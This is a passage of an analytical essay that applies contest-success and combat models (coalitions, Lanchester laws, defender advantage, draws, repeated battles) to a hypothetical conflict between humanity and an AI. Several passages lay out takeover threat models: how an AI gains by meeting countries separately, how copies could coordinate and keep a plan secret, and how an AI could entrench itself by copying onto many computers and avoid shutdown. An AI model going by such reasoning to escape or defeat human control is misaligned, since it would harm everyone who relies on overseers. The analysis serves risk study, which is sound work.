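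The formula for separate competition counts any country's win as a win for all of them. That makes sense if they are searching for a vaccine or a way to switch the AI off, since everyone benefits whoever finds it, but much less sense if the winner could dominate the others. Each country's own chance of winning is only 0.9% even when m is 0.5.

### How members' inputs combine

A coalition's performance doesn't always depend on its members' total effort. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, describes three common rules for turning members' efforts into a group's performance. Under the *sum* rule, only the total matters, as with money for a war or shells from several countries' factories. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the best member's effort matters, as in a search for a new weapon. Under the *weakest-link* rule, only the worst member's effort matters, as with a quarantine,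 a secret, or a ban on dangerous AI research that fails if one country ignores it.

Suppose three countries have inputs of 60, 30 and 10, and an AI has 100.

| Rule | Coalition's input | Coalition wins, m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Best shot | 60 | 38% | 26% |
| Weakest link | 10 | 9% | 1% |

A larger coalition isn't always stronger. If a country with an input of 5 joins, the coalition gets slightly stronger under the sum rule, stays the same under the best-shot rule and becomes half as strong under the weakest-link rule.

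Münster (2009), in *Group contest success functions*, extended the axioms for individual contests to groups, and Hausken (2016) restates the main results in *Axiomatization of Group Contest Success Functions*. As with individuals, each group's chance of winning is its share of the total weight, but a group's weight depends on each member's input. If scale invariance holds and moving effort between members makes no difference, the weight must be proportional to the members' total input raised to some power r. This gives the pooled formula above, with r = m.

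Münster's axioms require that extra effort by any member improve the group's chance of winning, which rules out the pure best-shot and weakest-link rules, where only the largest or smallest effort counts. Hausken also covers groups whose members' inputs multiply, so that the group has no chance if any member does nothing.

### Why members might hold back

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are worse at furthering their common interests. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it is tempted to *free-ride* on the others. Vilfredo Pareto had similarly argued that if a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives it all to one person, that person will work hard for it while the thousand will hardly resist.

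Free-riding can cancel the whole benefit of numbers. Suppose 100 countries compete against an AI that is ten times as effective per unit of input, each country has as much at stake as the AI, and m is 1. If the countries acted as a single decision-maker, their combined stake would be 100 times the AI's, and they would win 91% of the time. If each considered only its own stake, together they would commit no more than one country would alone, and they would win 9% of the time. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, prove that group size makes no difference when members' efforts simply add together, members have equal stakes and each unit of effort costs the same.

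Each extra hour of effort is usually harder to give than the last, though. Most people can spare an hour a week for a cause, but the sixtieth hour is much harder to find. A larger group can spread the work so that no member has to give that many hours. Esteban and Ray showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) that this advantage can outweigh free-riding.

Their result depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, which measures how quickly the cost of another unit of effort rises as a member contributes more. If the elasticity is 1, doubling a member's effort doubles the cost of the next unit. If it is above 1, larger groups win more often even when members must divide a fixed prize. If every member enjoys the whole prize, larger groups win more often at any elasticity above zero. The table applies their model to a group of 100 against one equally effective opponent.

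| Elasticity of marginal cost | Group wins if each member enjoys the whole prize | Group wins if members divide the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 82% |

Humanity's survival belongs mostly in the middle column, since one person's survival doesn't use up anyone else's. Territory or computers captured from an AI belong in the last column. Esteban and Ray point out that "divide and conquer" would be bad advice if small groups were more effective, because dividing an opponent would strengthen it.

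Other assumptions support Olson's pessimism about large groups. In *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, Pecorino and Temimi (2008) add a small fixed cost of taking part and find that large groups fail to provide a shared good if members mostly have to divide it. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (2020), Nöldeke and Peña study goods that need at least two contributors, where each person decides only whether to contribute. Even in the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, the chance of providing the good falls as the group grows.

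However, people differ in their interests and resources, as do countries. Oliver and Marwell argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that a larger group is more likely to contain a critical mass of members with enough of both to act. This favours larger groups when the cost of the shared good barely rises with the number who benefit. A defence against AI might work this way if a few rich countries would pay for most of it whatever the rest did.

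### Alliances in the laboratory

People free-ride much less in experiments than these theories predict. In a review of experiments, Sheremeta reports that groups in contests spent up to five times the predicted amount. In every reviewed experiment that varied group size, larger groups were more likely to win, even when theory predicted otherwise. In one field experiment, people picking oranges produced 35% more when their group competed with another for a bonus.

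People also overspend when they compete alone, typically by 72%, so solidarity doesn't account for all of this effort. But they overspend even more in groups, and inequality within groups doesn't seem to weaken the effect. Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018) found that contests involving groups with unequal members drew more effort than contests between groups of equals, contrary to several theories. Given these results, Olson's argument seems too pessimistic about small groups of people. The results are weaker evidence about a hundred governments, which have to answer to their own citizens and may distrust each other.

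Allies may also fight each other after they win. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), *Brothers in arms*, former allies fought over the spoils harder than strangers did, and expecting this fight made them put less into the joint effort. The drop in joint effort may be a fragile result, because a 2010 version of the paper reported that the expected fight did not discourage them. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let people choose whether to form an alliance. Weakly motivated players had reason to join and free-ride, and strong players had reason to stay out, but there was also evidence that choosing an alliance made people try harder.

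A decisive contest may help keep a coalition together. Münster's *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (2004) presents a model in which group members spend less on fighting one another when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. If the same is true of countries facing an AI, they would be most united when m is high, which is when pooling helps them most.

Teams may also be less prone to the discouragement effect. *Winner's Effort in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (Barbieri and Serena, 2024) studies contests in which members fight separate battles and the team needs to win most of them. A lone contestant who is behind expects to make the effort of catching up, but a team member can leave the later battles to teammates.

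### What dividing an army costs

Lanchester's equations show why the way a battle is fought can make unity valuable. Suppose two armies have x and y fighters, with effectiveness multipliers a and b. If every fighter can aim at any enemy, each army's rate of loss depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = b·y / (a·x), or a·x dx = b·y dy. Integrating both sides shows that a·x² − b·y² stays constant throughout the battle. The army with the larger product of effectiveness and the square of its numbers therefore wins, a result known as Lanchester's *square law*.

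In the other set of equations that Hwang gives, losses depend on the size of both armies. This suits armies that fire blindly into an area, because a shell hits more people if there are more people to hit:

dx/dt = −b·x·y and dy/dt = −a·x·y

Now dx/dy = b/a, so a·x − b·y stays constant, and the army with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers wins. This is the *linear law*, which also describes a series of one-to-one duels.

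Suppose two equally effective armies have 100 fighters each, but one sends its fighters in two groups of 50, one after the other. Under the linear law, the united army loses 50 fighters to each group and both armies are wiped out, so dividing the army makes no difference. Under the square law, the united army has √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87 fighters left after the first battle and 71 after the second, so it destroys an equal army and loses only 29 fighters. In general, under the square law, an army that fights in N equal groups, one at a time, has 1/N of the strength it would have if united.

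The square law also makes it harder for quality to replace numbers. If 100 robots face 10,000 soldiers, each robot must be 10,000 times as effective as a soldier to make the fight even. Under the linear law, 100 times is enough. A robot 100 times as effective is also enough under the square law if the soldiers arrive one group of 100 at a time, so an AI with few machines would gain a lot from meeting its opponents separately.

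In Lanchester's equations the stronger army always wins, but in random versions its odds of winning rise gradually with its advantage. Suppose 110 fighters face 100 equally good ones. If each new casualty is equally likely to come from either army, as in a series of fair duels, the larger army wins about 76% of the time. If an army's chance of suffering the next casualty is proportional to the number of enemies, as in the square law, the larger army wins about 88% of the time. With 200 against 100, the larger army is practically certain to win in both cases.

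In *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (Rinott, Scarsini and Yu, 2012), two teams each divide a fixed amount of strength among their gladiators. The gladiators fight one-on-one, the odds of each fight equal the ratio of the two gladiators' strengths, and the winner fights on at full strength. The stronger team should always divide its strength equally, but a much weaker team should give all of its strength to one gladiator. If two teams of ten have total strengths of 20 and 10, the weaker team wins 16% of the time by doing this, compared with 6% if it divides its strength equally.

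The advice reverses when the opponent is a single powerful gladiator. A hundred gladiators with a strength of 1 each have a 63% chance against one with a strength of 100, because the strong gladiator has to win a hundred fights in a row. If they gave all their strength to one champion, their chance would be 50%.

### Divide and conquer in conflicts over AI

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a political conflict between a pro-human movement, which wants AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and an AI replacement movement, which opposes such limits. The pro-human movement has h equal parts, and the replacement movement has g equal parts and is s times as strong in total.

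The movements fight one battle at a time along a line of positions. Whoever wins a battle advances one position, and a movement loses the conflict when it has been pushed off its end of the line. The ratio form gives the odds in each battle, and the model can also include an advantage for the defender. With m = 1 and no such advantage, the replacement movement's odds of winning a battle are r = s·h/g, and the pro-human movement wins the whole conflict with probability

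(1 − r^h) / (1 − r^(h+g))

or h/(h + g) if r is 1. The table shows what happens if the replacement movement has ten parts.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | It wins if the movements are equally strong | It wins if its opponent is four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 39% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.0001% |

Splitting a movement into more parts lets it survive more defeats but makes each part weaker. A few parts are better than one when the movements are equally strong. Park and Tegmark prove that staying undivided is best against a strong enough opponent.

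This conclusion depends on what the stronger side loses in a defeat. The table below compares four ways the conflict could work in the earlier example, where an AI is 100 times as strong as each of 100 countries.

| m | Countries pool | All compete at once | AI must win 100 fights in a row | Battles along a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 91% | 99.99% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% | 1% |
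| 2 | 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

*Chance that the AI loses*

In the last column, an AI that has already advanced loses only its latest gain when a country beats it. Making separate attempts is then disastrous for the countries, even if m is low. If a single defeat would destroy the AI, for example because the winner could shut it down everywhere, separate attempts are better than pooling as long as m is below about 1.08.

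Park and Tegmark also ask when members will agree to unite, since uniting requires a sacrifice from each member and any member can veto it. In the example with a fourfold disadvantage, uniting two parts raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, so a member who values victory at 100 will agree if it values its sacrifice at less than 21. A member will refuse if it thinks the opponent is too weak to make unity necessary or too strong for unity to help. Members will also refuse if they care too little about the future, underestimate the harm or expect to benefit from the other side's victory.

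As historical support, the paper describes Operation Compass, in which 36,000 British troops defeated 150,000 Italians in North Africa during the Second World War and captured 130,000 of them. The Italian camps were too far apart to help each other. By the square law, the British would have had to be 17 times as effective per soldier to match a united Italian army, but less than twice as effective to match ten groups of 15,000 fought one after another. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but Park and Tegmark chose cases in which division led to defeat, so their examples can't show how often that happens.

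Political conflicts also don't have to work like battles along a line. The paper mentions that Hollywood's writers won protections against AI after a 146-day strike. A union can keep such a contract even if another union loses its dispute.

### Are many copies of an AI one contestant?

Whether a thousand copies of an AI act as one contestant depends on their goals. If every copy cares only about the same final outcome, none gains by leaving the work to the others, so they can pool their inputs. If each copy cares about its own survival, or works for a different user, they have separate stakes and can free-ride as people do. In the simplest model, with constant costs and no shared decision-maker, a thousand such copies would commit no more input in total than one copy would alone.

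Copies with identical goals could still have trouble coordinating. If they couldn't communicate, they might act at different times and let humans defeat them separately. Keeping a plan secret is a weakest-link task, and if each of a thousand copies had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, the plan would stay secret only 37% of the time. Identical copies may also share blind spots, so a thousand of them searching for a new idea could be worth far fewer than a thousand independent attempts. Copying should help most with work in which each copy's output adds to the total, such as running more factories.

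Humans could try to make it harder for AI systems to coordinate by keeping copies of them on separate networks or under the control of different organisations. In Park and Tegmark's model with m = 1, a united human side facing AI systems four times as strong wins 20% of the time if the AI systems are united and 60% if they are divided into ten parts.

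## How much does a built-in advantage for the defender matter?

An army that defends its own ground often does better than an equal army that attacks it, partly because soldiers are safer behind cover than when they advance. The ratio form can include this advantage as a constant, d:

p(attacker) = R^m / (R^m + d)

In this section, R is the attacker's effective input divided by the defender's, before counting any benefit from defending. The attacker's odds of winning are R^m / d, where d is the defender's built-in advantage. If the sides are equal and d is 3, the odds are 1 to 3, so the attacker wins 25% of the time.

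Clark and Riis (1997) derived this formula from axioms in *Contest success functions: an extension*. Skaperdas's earlier derivation of the ratio form assumed that swapping two contestants' inputs would swap their chances. Clark and Riis dropped that assumption but kept scale invariance and Luce's axiom about removing alternatives. A side with input x then has weight a·x^m, where a can differ between sides but m is the same for all. The d in the formula is the defender's a divided by the attacker's. The proof needs at least three contestants, so for a war between two sides the formula has to be assumed.

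An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength for an even chance of winning. If each defender counts as much as three attackers, d is 3^m and the formula reproduces the rule for every m.

| m | Attacker wins at 1 to 1 | At 10 to 1 | At 100 to 1 | R needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 77% | 97% | 297 |
| 2 | 10% | 92% | 99.9% | about 30 |
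| 4 | 1% | 99% | 99.9999% | about 9.5 |

The figures in the last column are three times what an attacker would need without the defender's advantage. That difference matters a lot when the armies are similar but little when one is far stronger. If an AI had a thousand times humans' effective input, this advantage would raise humans' chance of winning from 0.1% to 0.3% if m is 1, and from one in a million to nine in a million if m is 2.

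The size of the army an attacker needs depends on m as well as on the defender's record in even battles. If defenders win 75% of evenly matched battles, d is 3. The attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage for an even chance if m is 1, but only 1.7 to 1 if m is 2 and 1.3 to 1 if m is 4.

### Head starts and thresholds

A model can also represent a defender's advantage as a head start or a threshold instead of a multiplier. A *head start* is a fixed amount added to the defender's weight, however much the defender commits. A *threshold* is a minimum input below which an attack can't succeed, as when an army has too few ships to cross a strait. Jia and colleagues describe a related contest in which the larger input wins only if it reaches a set minimum.

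The table compares a multiplier of 3, a head start of 200 and a threshold of 500 when both sides commit the same amount and m is 1.

| Each side's input | Attacker wins, multiplier | Head start | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 25% | just under 50% | 50% |

Someone who saw only contests with inputs of 100 couldn't tell the multiplier from the head start. But as both sides grow, the multiplier continues to affect the odds just as much, while the head start almost stops mattering. A sea or a mountain range might protect a country well against a small army but hardly at all against a vast one, and human defences that work against today's AI systems could become less effective in the same way.

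Scale invariance rules out head starts, because a fixed bonus matters less when everyone commits more. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives an example in which three contestants commit 2, 1 and 0 units and each has a head start of 1. The first contestant's chance of winning is 50% (3/6). If all three double their commitments, that chance rises to 56% (5/9).

Yu therefore replaces scale invariance with a weaker axiom about contestants' power over each other. A contestant's power over a rival is the fraction by which its input reduces the rival's chance of winning, compared with no input. The axiom requires the ratio of two contestants' power over each other to stay the same when everyone's input is multiplied by the same number. Together with Luce's axiom and the assumption that more input helps, the axiom gives weights of b + a·x^m, where x is the contestant's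 input and b is the head start.

Yu also shows that allowing head starts means dropping the assumption that a contestant who does nothing might as well be absent. That seems reasonable in war, since a country that hasn't mobilised can still be protected by its coastline. But the axioms don't explain where a head start comes from. Yu acknowledges Kirkegaard's complaint that formulas with head starts, unlike the ordinary ratio form, largely lack a basis in models of noisy performance.

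### The dispute over three to one

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Mearsheimer used the three-to-one rule to assess whether NATO could hold off the Warsaw Pact in Europe. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the military analyst Joshua Epstein objected, citing research by Trevor Dupuy, whose battle curves Hirshleifer also used. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, and Dupuy defended it in 1989 in the journal *International Security*, whose editors then closed the debate. The institute is named after Dupuy and sides with him.

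A 2014 US Army manual gives a stronger version of the rule, stating that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker with about three times their "equivalent strength". In a 2019 article, the institute tested this against the 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991 in its database of division-level battles that had both force ratios and outcomes. Attackers won 55% of the time when they had 1 to 1.5 times the defender's force, and 69% when they had 3 to 3.5 times.

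These figures contradict the manual if "equivalent strength" means numbers, but it could mean numbers adjusted for quality. An attacker might also succeed because its troops are better. At Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, according to the Dupuy Institute, German attacks at ratios of 1.18 to 1.87 succeeded 94% of the time, while Soviet attacks at ratios of 1.20 to 1.65 succeeded 50%.

Comparing attacks in both directions helps separate quality from the advantage of defending. The German attackers' odds of winning were about 16 to 1, and the Soviet attackers' were 1 to 1. If the German army's edge in quality was the same in attack and defense, then in the ratio form, multiplying the two odds and taking the square root cancels that edge. The result is 4 to 1, so an attacker of equal quality with roughly 1.4 times the defender's numbers would have won about 80% of the time, whereas the three-to-one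 rule would put its chance below 50%. This estimate rests on only 28 engagements.

A more serious problem is that generals choose when to attack. *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) found that outnumbered attackers won 54% of the time, and suggested that some had attacked because they had better morale, training or position. Attacks that generals called off because they expected to lose don't appear in such records. The data are therefore good evidence against the manual's historical claim, but they probably understate how much defending helps.

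Under Lanchester's deterministic square law, each defender must be nine times as effective as an attacker to hold off three times as many attackers. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, add randomness to that law and find that whether the 3:1 rule holds depends mainly on the two sides' relative combat effectiveness.

People also use the same name for different rules. One, which the Dupuy Institute attributes to the research organisation RAND, says that both sides lose the same fraction of their forces at 3 to 1. Another concerns the concentration of troops needed to break through at one point on a front. Under that rule, attackers can still win when total numbers are equal. If a defender spreads 100 soldiers evenly over ten points, an attacker with 100 can send 30 to each of three points and outnumber the defender three to one there.

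### How the balance shifts as both sides grow

Whether an attacker can find gaps in the defence depends on how many troops there are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, this often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They object to describing the balance with a single ratio, because this assumes that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million must offset $2 million.

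In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly along a front. The attacker packs as many troops as will usefully fit into each of a few points. At each point, the number who break through is

attackers − B × defenders

or zero if this is negative. B is the local ratio needed to break through, so this is a threshold on the ratio at each point. The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustrative values of ten points and B = 2, with room for 100 troops per side at each point.

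| Troops on each side | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|
| 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 120 |
| 300 | 120 |
| 400 | 80 |
| 500 | 0 |

If each side has 100 troops, the attacker sends all of them to one point, where they meet only 10 defenders. If each side has 500, the attacker can fill five points, but the 50 defenders at each are enough to stop 100 attackers. Once the defender has 500 troops, no number of attackers can break through, because only 100 fit at each point. Neither the ordinary ratio form nor the difference form behaves like this.

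The 1944 Normandy landings illustrate the mechanism. Allied deception made the Germans spread their forces over many plausible landing sites, and congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the attackers could not usefully have landed many more troops. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably.

An attacker's advantage in quality changes this result. If each attacker became ten times as effective, B would fall from 2 to 0.2, and 80 of every 100 attackers would get through even where the defender had packed in as many troops as possible. Saturating the front protects a defender from greater numbers only as long as its troops can match the attackers at each point. They might not be able to match a much more capable AI.

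The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of *zero days*, which are software vulnerabilities unknown to the people who make and use the software. Each side finds vulnerabilities at random, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. If there are 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds 10, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has on average 25. The average falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100.

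The few vulnerabilities that defenders miss matter more when the attacker is stronger. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and its human defenders find 90, an AI attacker that finds all 100 has 10 ways in and may need only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the contest. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, so defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find most vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

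The defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap in what they find more than human searchers do. Defenders who used a copy of the attacking AI might therefore do better than the model predicts. But an attacking AI that could find kinds of flaws no available tool detected would do better than one would expect from the number of flaws it found.

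Defence need not catch up with attack in every kind of conflict as both sides' forces grow. In one standard model of missile attacks, the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and each missile that gets through has an 80% chance of hitting a ship, 10 missiles against 20 interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors produce 20. Defenders probably can't form an unbroken barrier of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might come closer.

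Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to make these effects more important because it can cheaply increase the number of drones armies deploy and the number of vulnerabilities hackers find. A forecast that multiplies both sides' inputs by a thousand but leaves d unchanged could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

### Who is defending, AI or humans?

Humans start as the defenders in most AI takeover scenarios. They hold the territory, institutions and power switches that an AI would have to take to gain control. But a defender's advantage in one place is only weak evidence of its chance of defending many places.

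Suppose humans have a threefold advantage at each of ten critical systems, the sides are otherwise equal, and m is 1. Each system then holds 75% of the time. If the AI can attack all ten without weakening any of its attacks, and the outcomes are independent, all ten hold only 6% of the time. With 200 systems, each would have to hold 99.995% of the time for humans to have a 99% chance of losing none. This is a fair model of hacking, where a failed attempt may set the attacker back very little. It is a poor model of invasion, because an army that attacks everywhere has to divide its troops.

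The same arithmetic helps humans if the AI has to succeed everywhere, as it would if it were trying to kill every human. If there were 200 refuges and the AI had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A single weapon that worked against every refuge, such as a pathogen that no shelter could keep out, would remove this protection.

The AI can also become the defender. Once it had copied itself onto many computers, or taken over the factories and power stations it needed, humans would have to attack to regain control, and might have to find every copy. Suppose the AI has three times humans' effective input, m is 1, and the defender has a threefold advantage. The AI wins 50% of the time if it has to attack and 90% if humans do. Humans would therefore have a strong reason to act before the AI was established.

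Defending can help both sides in a long conflict. Park and Tegmark model this by raising each movement's odds in battles on its own territory and lowering them by the same factor on its opponent's. Suppose each movement has two parts, the AI replacement movement is twice as strong, and m is 1. The pro-human movement wins 20% of the time without a home advantage, but only 15% if fighting at home triples a movement's odds. The advantage makes both movements' territory harder to capture, so the conflict lasts 6.4 battles on average instead of 3.6. The extra time helps the weaker movement only if it values holding out, as it would if a stalemate meant survival.

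## What happens when a contest can end in a draw or be fought again?

The formulas so far always produce a winner. But armies can dig in along a front for years, governments cancel projects that firms are racing to finish, and about a quarter of professional soccer matches end in a draw. Economists model draws in two main ways, which lead to opposite predictions about very large conflicts.

One way is to add a constant, s, to the denominator of the general form:

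p1 = f1 / (s + f1 + f2)

The chance of a draw is s / (s + f1 + f2), where f1 and f2 are the two sides' weights, which equal x^m in the ratio form. The formula treats nature as a third contestant with a constant weight s. Jia and colleagues credit Loury with applying it to patent races in 1979. Blavatskyy (2010) derived it from axioms in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*.

Suppose that each day one firm has a 3% chance of finishing an invention, its rival has a 1% chance, and there is a 1% chance that a new law makes the invention worthless. The first firm then wins about 60% of the time, its rival 20% and nobody 20%. The first firm's odds against its rival are still 3 to 1, because the possibility of a draw reduces both firms' chances in the same proportion.

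The other way is to require a margin of victory:

p1 = f1 / (f1 + c·f2) and p2 = f2 / (f2 + c·f1)

where c is greater than 1. Jia derived this form from noisy performance in *Contests with the Probability of a Draw* (2012). If m is 1 and c is 2, a side wins only if it performs at least twice as well as its opponent. With R = 10, the stronger side wins 10/12 of the time, or 83%. The weaker side wins 1/21 of the time, or 5%, and the other 12% of contests are draws.

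Without the margin, the weaker side would win 9% of the time and lose the rest. The margin cuts its chance of winning almost in half but raises its chance of avoiding defeat from 9% to 17%.

According to *Contests with draws* (Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, 2019), Jia's approach gives the fixed-s form if victory requires a set difference in performance, and the margin form if it requires a set ratio. A set difference becomes trivial when both sides are huge, but a set ratio, such as performing twice as well as the enemy, gets no easier to achieve. The table uses s = 100, c = 2 and m = 1.

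| Inputs | Chance of a draw, fixed s | Chance of a draw, margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 83% | 33% |
| 100 against 100 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 against 10,000 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1,000 against 100 | 8% | 12% |
| 100,000 against 10,000 | 0.1% | 12% |

If the fixed-s form is right, a conflict in which an AI and humans both command enormous resources will almost certainly have a winner. If the margin form is right, the size of the conflict doesn't affect the chance of a stalemate, which is low only if one side is far stronger.

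Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak propose a third form, in which a side must win several tasks to win the contest. Suppose two candidates compete for a promotion that goes only to someone who is better at both of two tasks. With R = 10 and m = 1, the stronger candidate wins both tasks 82.6% of the time, the weaker one wins both 0.8% of the time, and they draw the remaining 16.5%. The chance of a draw again depends on how equal the sides are, not on how much they commit. If someone is promoted, the odds that it is the stronger candidate are 100 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for winning a single task.

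### Draws in soccer and in disputes between states

*An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* (Yıldızparlak, 2018) tested all three forms on more than 10,000 matches from seven national leagues. It used the average market value of the players in each line-up as the team's input and included a multiplier for playing at home. The margin form and the several-tasks form fitted the results about equally well, and both clearly better than the fixed-s form. Yıldızparlak helped invent the several-tasks form, but bias is unlikely to explain its good fit, because Jia's margin form did about as well.

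The English and Turkish leagues show why the fixed-s form did badly. Draws made up 25.5% of the English matches and 25.7% of the Turkish ones, although English line-ups were worth more than four times as much. The typical relative gap between opponents was similar in the two leagues, so the fixed-s form, with the same s in both, would predict fewer draws in England. Across all seven leagues, a larger gap in value between the teams made a draw less likely, but their combined value had no clear effect.

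Soccer is weaker evidence about war because a match ends after a set time whether or not anyone is ahead. The fixed-s form may still suit contests that outside events can end, such as a patent race.

Stalemate also seems to be common between states. Caruso and Xiang's *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending* reports that more than half of the *militarized interstate disputes* in a 2005 dataset by the political scientist Zeev Maoz ended in stalemate. But most people wouldn't call many of these disputes wars. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, by Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), defines them as incidents in which one state deliberately threatens, displays or uses force against another. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States, Britain and France threatened Jordan, which took no military action against them. The dataset records those disputes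 as stalemates, although the war itself ended in a clear victory over Iraq. The figure therefore probably overstates how often serious wars end in stalemate.

Possible stalemates may also make states arm more heavily. Caruso and Xiang add stalemates to Hirshleifer's model of guns and butter, and assume that a stalemate destroys most of what the two states produce. Using the fixed-s form with s = 1, they find that both states spend more on weapons to make a stalemate less likely. The effect is tiny when resources are large. If each state has 100 units and a stalemate destroys everything, each puts 50.2 units into weapons instead of 50. In the margin form with c = 2, each puts in 57 units. Caruso and Xiang also found that stalemates increased military spending in data covering all states from 1886 to 1989.

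### How repetition turns a small edge into near-certain victory

Many conflicts consist of a series of battles, none of which settles the matter alone. Suppose that, as in Park and Tegmark's model when both movements have N parts, the sides keep fighting until one has won N more rounds than the other. The stronger side's odds in each round are R^m. Its odds of winning the whole series are then

odds = R^(mN)

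Swapping the winner of every round in a sequence that ends with the stronger side N wins ahead gives a sequence that ends with the weaker side N wins ahead. The original has N more wins for the stronger side than its mirror image does, so it is R^(mN) times as likely. Every sequence that ends in victory for the stronger side has such a mirror image, so the stronger side's odds of winning the series are also R^(mN).

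If the stronger side wins 60% of rounds, its odds in each round are 1.5 to 1. If the series ends when one side leads by ten wins, the stronger side's odds of winning the series are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, which is a 98.3% chance. Such a series lasts about 48 rounds on average.

| Chance of winning each round | Lead of 3 needed | Lead of 10 needed | Lead of 30 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 60% | 77% |
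| 55% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% | 99.9995% |

*The stronger side's chance of winning the series*

Requiring a lead of N has the same effect as multiplying m by N. If m were 0.5, an AI with twice humans' effective input would win 59% of single rounds but 97% of series that required a lead of ten. Drawn rounds don't prevent this effect, because they leave the lead unchanged. Someone who estimated m from single battles and applied it to a long war could therefore badly underestimate how decisive the war would be.

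The odds of winning the war also depend on the rule for ending the series. If the first side to win ten rounds wins the war, however many the other has won, a side that wins 60% of rounds wins the war 81% of the time instead of 98%. The series then lasts at most 19 rounds, so luck has less time to average out.

### When the rounds affect each other

The formula R^(mN) assumes that the rounds are independent, with the same odds each time. If one unknown fact affects every round, playing more rounds doesn't average it out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden flaw that lets humans win every round, and that without the flaw it wins 60% of rounds. Its chance of winning the series can't exceed 90%, however many rounds are played.

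The formula also assumes that both sides can survive falling behind. An AI with a 60% chance of winning each round would win the contest only 34% of the time if it needed a ten-round lead but humans could shut it down the first time it fell one round behind. Such an AI would have a strong reason to avoid a long series of small conflicts, even if it were the favourite in every one.

Independence also fails when earlier results change how hard the sides try. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study two equally strong contestants who choose their effort in each battle. If victory requires a fixed lead in battles won, winning one battle raises the winner's incentive to win the next relative to the loser's. Once one side is far enough ahead, the other practically gives up, even if many battles remain before the contest formally ends.

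The effect is large even in a short contest. Suppose m is 1 and two equal contestants fight until one leads by two battles. In Deng and colleagues' model, whoever wins the first battle has an 81% chance of winning the second and a 91% chance of winning overall. If the battles were independent, those chances would be 50% and 75%. Luck in the first battle therefore gives one contestant a lasting advantage, which an observer could easily mistake for greater strength.

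Deng and colleagues find the opposite when victory requires a long run of consecutive wins. One loss erases the leader's progress, so the other side keeps trying. While victory is still far away, each side's overall chance of winning stays close to 50%, and together they spend almost the full value of the prize. Random events that return both sides to the start have a similar effect.

In this result, the contestants are equal, and the advantage that comes only from having won the early battles disappears. A real advantage still matters when victory requires consecutive wins. For example, a side with a fixed 60% chance of winning each round has a 97% chance of being the first to win ten in a row.

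### Who benefits from a draw?

In boxing, a champion who draws a title fight usually keeps the title. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (Goel and Goyal, 2023) represents this with q, the probability that a side receives the prize after a draw. A side's total chance of getting the prize is its chance of winning outright plus q times the chance of a draw. For a champion who keeps the title after a draw, q is 1, as it is for any side that only needs to avoid losing.

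If draws count as success for the defender, the fixed-s form gives the defender a head start of s, and the margin form gives it a multiplier of c. Yu likewise shows that one can treat a contest with head starts as a contest with draws, in which a second lottery awards the prize if nobody wins the first. A defender's advantage may therefore exist only because a draw is enough for the defender.

In the earlier example with R = 10, humans who only needed a draw would succeed 17% of the time, provided the fighting stopped after a draw. If the AI could attack again after every draw until somebody won, humans' chance would fall to 5%, because each draw would give the stronger side another chance to win by the required margin. That is lower than the 9% chance humans would have if draws were impossible.

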